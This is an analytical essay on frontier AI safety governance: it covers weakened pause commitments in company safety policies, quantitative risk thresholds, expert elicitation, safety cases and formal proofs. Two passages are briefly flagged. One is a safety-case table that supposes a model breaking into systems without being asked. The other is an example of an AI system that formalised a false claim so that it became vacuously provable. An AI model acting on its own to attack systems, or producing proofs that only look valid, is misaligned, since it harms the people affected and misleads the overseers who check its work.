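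Williams and Freund's third option does not remove the temptation they describe in the second. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to go ahead partly because its marginal risk is small, even when it judges the industry's total risk to be high. It adds some protection by requiring Anthropic to disclose the reasoning and compare itself with competitors. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Williams and Freund also note that the company still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should press harder for it.

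People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said the biggest change was a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic could always amend the policy, and that since 2024 a footnote had allowed it to lower its safeguards if rivals did not have them. They also argue that a policy for a completely new kind of risk was bound to change a great deal.

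Critics answer that the promise to pause was the main point of the policy, not a detail that Anthropic might adjust as it learned more. Some say employees had told them to hold the company to the promise, and that people relied on it when making career decisions. They argue that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can withdraw its promise as soon as keeping it becomes difficult.

The 2023 text supports the critics' reading of the promise. "We commit to pause" is explicit, and Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its announcement of the policy was a little softer, saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. The defenders are right that the promise was never permanent, and about the footnote from 2024 onwards. But while the 2023 policy was in force, a competitor's carelessness did not excuse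 Anthropic from pausing, except in the emergency case. To carry on, Anthropic would first have had to amend the policy publicly.

Anthropic's board must still approve amendments to the policy, but the rule on public notice is weaker. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.4 allows it to publish them on the day they take effect. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

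Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* described a delay in training (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

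Anthropic's decision to pause is evidence that a company may still pause after dropping its promise to do so. Version 3.1 of its safety policy had already stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would pause when it would rather not, which is when a promise matters most.

In an essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). This sounds as absolute as the 2023 promise, but that promise required a pause if safeguards were missing, which an auditor could have checked, while the new one applies only if the company's leaders change their minds about whether AI can be built safely.

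### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed similarly in 2025. The first version, from December 2023, scored the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced these scores with the current requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to the company's judgment.

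The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In June 2026, OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI should not belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

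Google DeepMind was the least categorical of the three from the start. When it published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it said it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps, if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it said its response "may" involve a hold. It also presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic adopted much the same structure a year later, but had more to withdraw because it had promised more. xAI has moved the other way on measurement by setting numerical limits on some test results.

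Many of these frameworks grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a framework and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

That last clause is a binary promise with no exception for competitors, but it leaves much open because each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, and version 3.4 does not mention them. A policy that allows a company to proceed because its marginal risk is small, even when the total risk is high, seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording. Anthropic could reply that it is entitled to define its threshold by marginal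 risk, which the commitments do not clearly rule out. But if every company did the same, each could keep its promise while the total risk kept rising.

### Political pledges in late 2026

Politicians have continued to use absolute language. In November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The word "always" rules out a tolerable failure rate or a stated level of confidence. But the agreement would bind nobody until other governments accepted it, and they would also have to settle what control means. Some might accept a working off switch, while others might want a person to approve every important decision.

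Absolute promises are easier to make when their terms are vague, because they are harder to prove wrong. A government that promises to keep humans in control may never face a test that everyone accepts, while a company that promises to keep a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 can find out within an afternoon of testing that it was wrong.

Promises of specific acts avoid this problem, and companies still make them. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access much like an employee's. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did, and Amodei writes that the evaluators have since started work. He also writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps" for the rest of the industry. Anthropic would break its promise if it shut the evaluators out, but a company that ignores the accord's recommendation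 has not broken a promise.

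## How risk thresholds for frontier AI are set and estimated

Most company safety policies set capability thresholds, not risk thresholds. Researchers have borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation for setting risk thresholds and estimating whether a model stays below them. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs for the worst harms are guesses.

### From a tolerance to a required safeguard

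*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) starts with a risk threshold, which it calls a risk tolerance. Ideally, this tolerance quantifies both likelihood and severity. Where severity is hard to measure, the framework allows a probability limit for a described event instead, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

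The developer then breaks the path from the model to the harm into steps, estimates each one, and turns the result into pairs of measurable indicators. In each pair, a key risk indicator measures a sign of danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of attacks they stop. Once a model reaches the trigger score, the safeguards must reach the matching level, and development stops if they can't.

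Any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguard strength determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice developers can mainly adjust how capable the model is. To tie test scores to real-world risk, the researchers suggest asking experts which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points, then building the test from those tasks.

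Suppose that 1,000 people a year seek a chat model's help with a nerve agent attack. The safeguards fail against 2% of them, and 0.1% of those who get help go on to kill a large number of people. The expected number of catastrophes is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year,

or one every 50 years. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk is 200 times too high. Without safeguards the model would lead to about one catastrophe a year, so safeguards that meet the tolerance may fail against only 1 attacker in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent tests without a failure.

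The formula counts attackers, so the failure rate used in it should be per attacker rather than per request. If each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who sends 100 independent requests has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that used its per-request failure rate in the formula would understate the risk from that person almost a hundredfold.

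None of the three inputs is likely to be accurate. The table shows what happens if the true values differ from the estimates by a factor of ten.

| True values | Catastrophes per year | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.02 | 200 times |
| One input ten times higher | 0.2 | 2,000 times |
| One input ten times lower | 0.002 | 20 times |
| Two inputs ten times lower | 0.0002 | 2 times |
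| All three ten times lower | 0.00002 | One fifth |

The model fails unless all three estimates are far too pessimistic, so a very rough calculation is good enough here. A rough calculation would not be enough if the safeguards failed against only 1 attacker in 10,000, because the estimated risk would then equal the tolerance and a tenfold error in any input could change whether the model passes.

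Uncertainty also raises the expected harm. If the low, middle and high values of one input seem equally likely, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.074 a year, compared with 0.02 using the middle value alone, because the high value adds much more than the low value takes away. An analyst who reports only the middle estimate therefore makes the model look safer than their own beliefs imply.

### Tolerances from other industries

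In *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's original policy, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) looked at how much risk other industries accept of events that kill at least 1,000 people. It concluded that the maximum risk should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year, with a "broadly acceptable" level generally about a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively suggested using the maximum range for Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold and the lower range for ASL-3. It thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than this.

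The loosest and strictest limits differ by up to a factor of a million. A model with an estimated risk of 1 in 1 million a year would be well within the loosest limit but 10,000 times over the strictest, so the choice of limit can matter as much as the estimate. Regulators' limits also vary widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which a British limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 1 billion.

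A risk limit borrowed from another industry also needs a defined scope, because the total risk depends on what the limit covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million per rocket launch for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. AI has no agreed unit like the launch or the flight hour. If ten companies each release five models, and every model just meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 200 a year.

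For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. But the added risk depends on the baseline it is measured against, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines. Two companies could therefore publish different risk estimates for equally dangerous models without either making a mistake.

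*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compares how the nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation industries set limits on risk. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in 1 million. Britain relies less on numbers and more on reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In all four industries, a government agency typically decides what risk is acceptable and the company must prove that it complies, whereas AI companies mostly set their own limits and assess their own compliance.

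Regulators also accept more risk from activities that bring larger benefits. Shipping regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

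Cybercrime is the best-studied case, since it happens often enough to provide some data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

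The researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again, to find out how AI changes these numbers. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They repeated this for AI models able to solve harder and harder test tasks. A simulation then drew values from one expert at a time, so that disagreement between experts widened the range of results.

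The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Experts whose estimates were far from the group average should arguably have given wider ranges, but many did not. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert estimated that an input would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting figure. The average total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few very bad outcomes pulled it up.

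Nine people could not supply the thousands of estimates needed for all nine risk models, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. Nobody knows whose estimates were closer to the truth. Claude also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because that model could solve the easier tasks too.

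AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. But these results rest largely on Claude's estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also proposes replacing expert panels with language models, but it cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. The nuclear industry relies on expert estimates too, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out, but nuclear engineers know much more about how a reactor fails than anyone knows about how criminals will use next year's AI models.

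### Combining and updating the estimates

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also used. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. For example, an arrow might run from the quality of the malicious code an AI model writes to whether an attack succeeds. When a new test shows that the code has improved, software recalculates the probabilities of all the variables that depend on code quality.

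These networks can start from expert opinion and give it less weight as data accumulate. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of attacks of some kind succeed, and the analysts give this opinion the weight of 50 observed attacks. If 60 of the next 150 real attacks succeed, the estimate rises to 35%.

The Berkeley group sees this as an improvement on company thresholds that treat a model just below a line as safe and one just above it as dangerous, but it also lists problems. Many networks treat each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Someone must also keep revising the diagram, because new data can't correct for a missing arrow. Even a perfect network would only estimate the risk, and people would still have to decide how much to tolerate.

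### A worked estimate for cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong safeguards would have to be to keep added harm from cybercrime below $1 billion. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It then estimates that public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year. To stay below the $1 billion limit, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

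The result for public access is fairly robust. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion, the added harm is still about $13.6 billion. About 73% of the original figure comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where AI also helps defenders, but removing all of it would still leave about $18 billion. The result for access limited to vetted customers is much less certain. The added harm is below $1 billion under the central assumptions, but close to the limit if the cost of cybercrime is near the top of its range.

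However, Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, including how much each kind of access exposes the model to attackers. The $1 billion limit also doesn't suit their estimate well. They took it from California's Senate Bill 53, which applies it to a single incident, while their total adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Exceeding the limit therefore indicates a large amount of ordinary crime, not necessarily a catastrophe.

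Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards applies once a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget, regardless of the dollar figures. No model from before 2026 had done so, but in tests that spring GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They preferred this binary rule partly because any particular success rate would be easier to dispute. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, to keep the result from depending on one lucky run. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this condition. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

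For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence for a numerical estimate. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing a biological agent to evading detection. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model provides useful knowledge. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with turning an agent into a weapon or releasing it, although these stages could matter most. The method therefore works better for fraud and hacking than for the mass killings that many safety policies were written to prevent.

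### Numbers in company policies

A few companies have put numbers in their policies, and Jackson and colleagues collected those related to cyberattacks. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's refers to finding flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this figure. All three numbers measure a model's capabilities rather than the probability of harm.

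xAI's framework of August 2025 defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. This is a measure of severity with no probability attached. The framework also set a condition for release, that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It had no similar limit for cyberattacks and relied on a "basic refusal policy" instead.

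Campos and colleagues would call the 1 in 20 limit a key control indicator, because it measures how often the safeguards fail in a test. If 1 in 20 attackers got through in the nerve agent example, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.05 a year, or 500 times the tolerance. That comparison is only illustrative, since a share of test questions is not a share of attackers. But xAI published no calculation connecting its limit to an acceptable level of harm, so readers cannot tell why it chose 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 2,000. One advantage of the limit is that anyone with the questions and access to the model could check whether the model meets it.

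### Whether the estimate should decide

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a company can set it at the same level for hacking and for biological weapons. Capability thresholds chosen without one may allow far more risk in one area than in another. Setting the risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to justify the risk after seeing an estimate.

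They advise against basing the decision on the estimate alone, mainly because it is still too unreliable. They suggest that, until estimates improve, a company that exceeds a risk threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This seems sensible given how far apart the ransomware estimates were, but it also makes for a weak promise. A company that promises only to consider an estimate can do so and still release the model.

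Critics of numerical estimates worry about false precision, because a figure of 0.02 catastrophes a year looks like a measurement even though it may come from multiplying three guesses. Jackson and colleagues reply that a Bayesian network produces a range of possibilities instead of a single score. Murray and colleagues add that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, while words such as "significant" do not. Both replies are good reasons to publish estimates, but a range can be falsely precise too. In the ransomware study, the experts simulated by Claude agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because one model simulated all five.

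A related objection is that unprecedented events have no base rate, or record of how often they have happened. Analysts can partly get around this by separately estimating the steps that lead to an event, some of which do have a record. Researchers have done this with Bayesian networks for ship collisions and for chains of accidents in chemical plants. Near misses and smaller incidents can also provide data. But a calculation includes only the paths to disaster that somebody thought of, and for a new technology the missing paths could make up most of the risk.

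Companies also have a motive to produce low estimates of their own risk, and a binding threshold would strengthen it. Small adjustments compound when probabilities are multiplied. If a company divides an attack into five steps and reports each step's probability at 60% of its honest estimate, the overall probability falls about thirteenfold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest bringing in outside assessors and having a different person estimate each step, and they think regulators may need to make their own estimates. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators also assess their own risks, but they answer to a regulator that sets the limit and can refuse a licence.

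### The charge of unwarranted confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that AI companies' safety frameworks lack numbers. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the views are their own and not necessarily MIRI's. They examined five company frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating that risk.

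Collman and colleagues argue that AI developers' safety frameworks treat whatever they leave out as safe. Google DeepMind, for example, described safeguards for models "reaching" a dangerous capability level. Collman and colleagues would write "assessed as reaching", because a test can miss a capability that the model has. Anthropic's policy called for a compelling case that none of the dangers it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Yet it set aside highly persuasive AI because this was not well enough understood. Collman and colleagues would accept leaving persuasion out if there were good support for the claim that its risk was below some percentage, but not because it is poorly understood.

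They want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that tests miss something and the residual risk they will accept, even if some of the numbers are guesses. A company could reply that leaving a danger out of a policy is not the same as calling it negligible, which is a fair reading of the text. But a company that releases a model accepts the unknown dangers along with the known ones, and if it considers the total risk acceptable, it must have at least a rough idea of how large that total is. This weakens the objection that any number for unknown dangers would be invented.

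Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates to show unacceptable risks, because they think superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely lead to disaster. Their case for publishing estimates does not depend on that belief, since someone who thinks the risk is tiny has just as much reason to want the companies' figures published.

Ratings in words, such as the "very unlikely" in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, give a rough idea of the risk, but nobody can tell from them whether it is within a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

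## How far arguments and proofs can support a claim that AI is safe

Whether a company states its risk as a number or as "very unlikely", readers need reasons to believe the claim. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, developers often present these reasons in a safety case. A safety case can support a claim strongly or weakly, but it rarely makes the claim certain. Some researchers hope to do better with formal proofs, which show mathematically that a system cannot break a stated rule.

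### From a safety claim to a test result

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective that defines "safe enough", an argument that the system meets that objective, evidence for the argument, and a scope that sets out the conditions under which the conclusion holds.

In one sketch of a safety case for a chat model, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and a report from outside red-teamers. The case covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI assistant watches for misuse. It allows for some improvement from better prompting and extra training, but the developer must write a new case if the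 model improves by more than that.

To complete a safety case, a developer must show that it ran the tests in its own policy and also explain why passing them makes the risk acceptable. That explanation is difficult in this example because no test of a model's abilities can measure a 1 in 10 million chance of mass death. The case depends heavily on expert judgment about which abilities would be dangerous.

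In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study an argument, taken from another group's template, that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through hacking. The table follows the argument from its top claim down to a test result, with a possible doubt at each step.

| Claim | What could be wrong |
|---|---|
| Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk | Nobody may have defined "unacceptable" |
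| The model would not help attackers with known kinds of attack, and poses no risk of new kinds | A model that breaks into systems without being asked may fit neither description |
| A model that fails the chosen tasks could not help a real attacker | The tasks may be harder than a real attack, or "help" may mean something different here |
| The model failed the tasks | The testers may not have drawn out its full ability |

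A developer can't test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on a quick response to new attacks. The developer has one day to detect a new kind of attack, five days to update the safety case and one day to take the model offline. Meeting all three deadlines would limit the damage but would not support the claim of "no risk", because an attacker could do a lot of harm in a week.

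The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm also stops working as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on this argument, but by spring 2026 the strongest models could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop attackers, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm.

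### Words, probabilities and lists of doubts

A developer can express its confidence in an argument in words, as a probability, or by listing the doubts it has not resolved. Words are easy to misread. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) notes that American decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Numbers can mislead too. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, although engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

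Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and checking safety cases, puts more weight on finding doubts. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The developer must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or openly accept it after judging the remaining risk negligible. Until then, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

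Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, say an assurance case should leave no credible doubt that could change the decision. They say this requires "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. They were writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, and nobody understands a large language model that well.

A list of doubts helps a decision-maker see what might go wrong, but not how likely it is. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate a probability for the claim that the developer can respond to a new kind of attack within seven days. They divided the support for this claim into seven parts, such as the evidence that monitoring would detect the attack within a day and the assumption that this evidence is relevant. For illustration, they gave the parts made-up probabilities of between 60% and 90%. If the parts are independent, the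 chance that all seven are right is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. Here they total 150%, so it gives no confidence. To reach 95% confidence by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part, and the seven-day claim is only a small piece of the whole case.

The calculation can still help a developer decide what to work on. Raising confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 85% would lift the total from 17% to 25%. Raising confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80% to 90% would lift it only to 20%. But multiplication also penalises thorough developers, because the total falls when a developer writes down a previously unstated assumption, even though the system is no more dangerous.

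Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both these calculations, but their 2025 report no longer recommends either for general use. Their new method takes account of why an argument has several parts. For example, suppose two unrelated checks each find 90% of a program's faults. Together they find 99%, so the second check should increase confidence, but multiplying the two figures would reduce it to 81%. If both checks miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Multiplication makes more sense for the seven-day response, where detection, updating and shutdown all have to work.

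### Counterexamples from NASA

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016, with a follow-up paper in 2017), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that 12 published methods of calculating confidence give trustworthy results. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks. Most of the others used Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief in a claim from lack of knowledge about it, or a related theory. The researchers reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed some details to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine methods. They could not test the other three this way because those methods had no suitable published examples.

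In one counterexample, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence that the developer had dealt with each of the first 20 scored 0.8 for strength. Graydon and Holloway cut one of these scores to 0.05, but the overall safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. A manager who looked only at the overall score could easily miss an uncontrolled hazard. They then combined 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the overall score fell to 0.08.

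With another method, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Someone who is almost sure that the list has gaps should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

Most of the proposals offered no evidence beyond an example with a plausible answer. One included an experiment with 31 master's students, and another a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without much better evidence that these methods work, nobody should use them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They suggested testing whether different analysts get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

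Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these problems because reviewers check the logic before anyone calculates a probability, and would reject a safety case with an uncontrolled hazard at that stage. This answers the example with 21 hazards well, but the calculation then has a much smaller role, since reviewers have already decided that every claim is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how analysts divide up an argument. If one claim has 95% confidence and another 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each with 95%, raises the average to 91%. They call this example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence. But this prevents the inflated average only if assessors remember to lower their figures. They also reply with an argument about how the method should work, whereas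 Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments and accident records.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety assurance, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers rely on the safety case's good record in other industries but leave out much of what engineers in those industries do. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers mostly write about whether a finished model is safe to release.

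Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also criticise the hacking template for attaching evidence to its claim about new attacks without explaining how the evidence supports that claim. They fear "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork for a decision that the company has already made.

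Under this proposal, developers would identify hazards early and record what they did about each one. To keep a model from helping with chemical weapons, for example, a developer might examine what the model learns from its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and add further safeguards. Someone with the authority to decide would then accept the remaining risk or pay for more work.

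The criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who say that developers should start a safety case early and update it after release. But a record of decisions made during training would give reviewers information they cannot get from a final test. It is less clear how much this would raise their confidence, because AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, whereas aircraft engineers can predict how a thicker spar will affect a wing's strength.

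Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving programs correct, can handle large general-purpose neural networks. They note that engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for ordinary software. AI has since made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce.

### What a formal proof covers

In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, and proves that a mathematical model of the program always meets it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that this makes writing proofs a good job for AI even though AI makes mistakes, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. A proof that passes gives a binary guarantee, which holds for every input the theorem covers,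 with no failure rate or confidence level.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. The work took 20 person-years. The original 2009 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, as well as the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor.

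Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude proved that small test programs built from the libraries would not crash, whatever the input. It found bugs that people had missed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

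EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 test programs and every input smaller than 64 megabytes, far more inputs than anyone could try. The proofs show that on each of these inputs the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Unlike the original seL4 proof, they do not depend on trusting a compiler, because they concern compiled code. But they depend on a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, and they do not show that the tested library is safe on other processors.

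The proofs also do not show that the libraries work properly. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square could pass, as long as it never crashed. The proofs do not cover parts of a library that the test programs do not use.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, warn that a valid proof can be worthless if nobody checks what it proves. In their example, researchers asked an AI system to formalise the deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The system added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and logicians count an if-then statement as true when its "if" part is never met, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the system's version.

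The mathematical model of the program can be wrong too. In one set of tests, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software that had almost perfect grammar but scored only about 46% on whether they matched the code. Claude's October proofs were less exposed to these problems because "does not crash" is a short rule that a computer can apply, and it is much easier to write down than "does no harm".

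### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using proofs for AI systems that act in the outside world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate. When harm can't be ruled out completely, the proof can establish an upper limit on its probability.

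Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a chemical tank. The world model would contain equations for how the pressure changes when a valve opens or closes, and the specification might require the pressure to stay below 10 bar. The verifier would prove that no sequence of the AI's commands could take the modelled pressure above that limit. If the real valve is rusty and closes more slowly than the model assumes, the tank could burst even though the proof is valid.

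Critics object that every world model leaves something out. Engineers know a lot about tanks, but nobody has equations for what a million people will do with a chat model's answers. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because the same chemistry information could help a student with an exam or a terrorist with a weapon.

Supporters of the proposal reply that the world model does not need to be exact. Engineers could prove that the tank is safe for any closing time between one and ten seconds. They could also monitor the real tank and hand control to a simpler backup system if the tank stopped behaving as the model predicts. This is a good reply for a tank, where engineers can list most of what might vary and the backup has time to act. It is much weaker for a chat model, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer.

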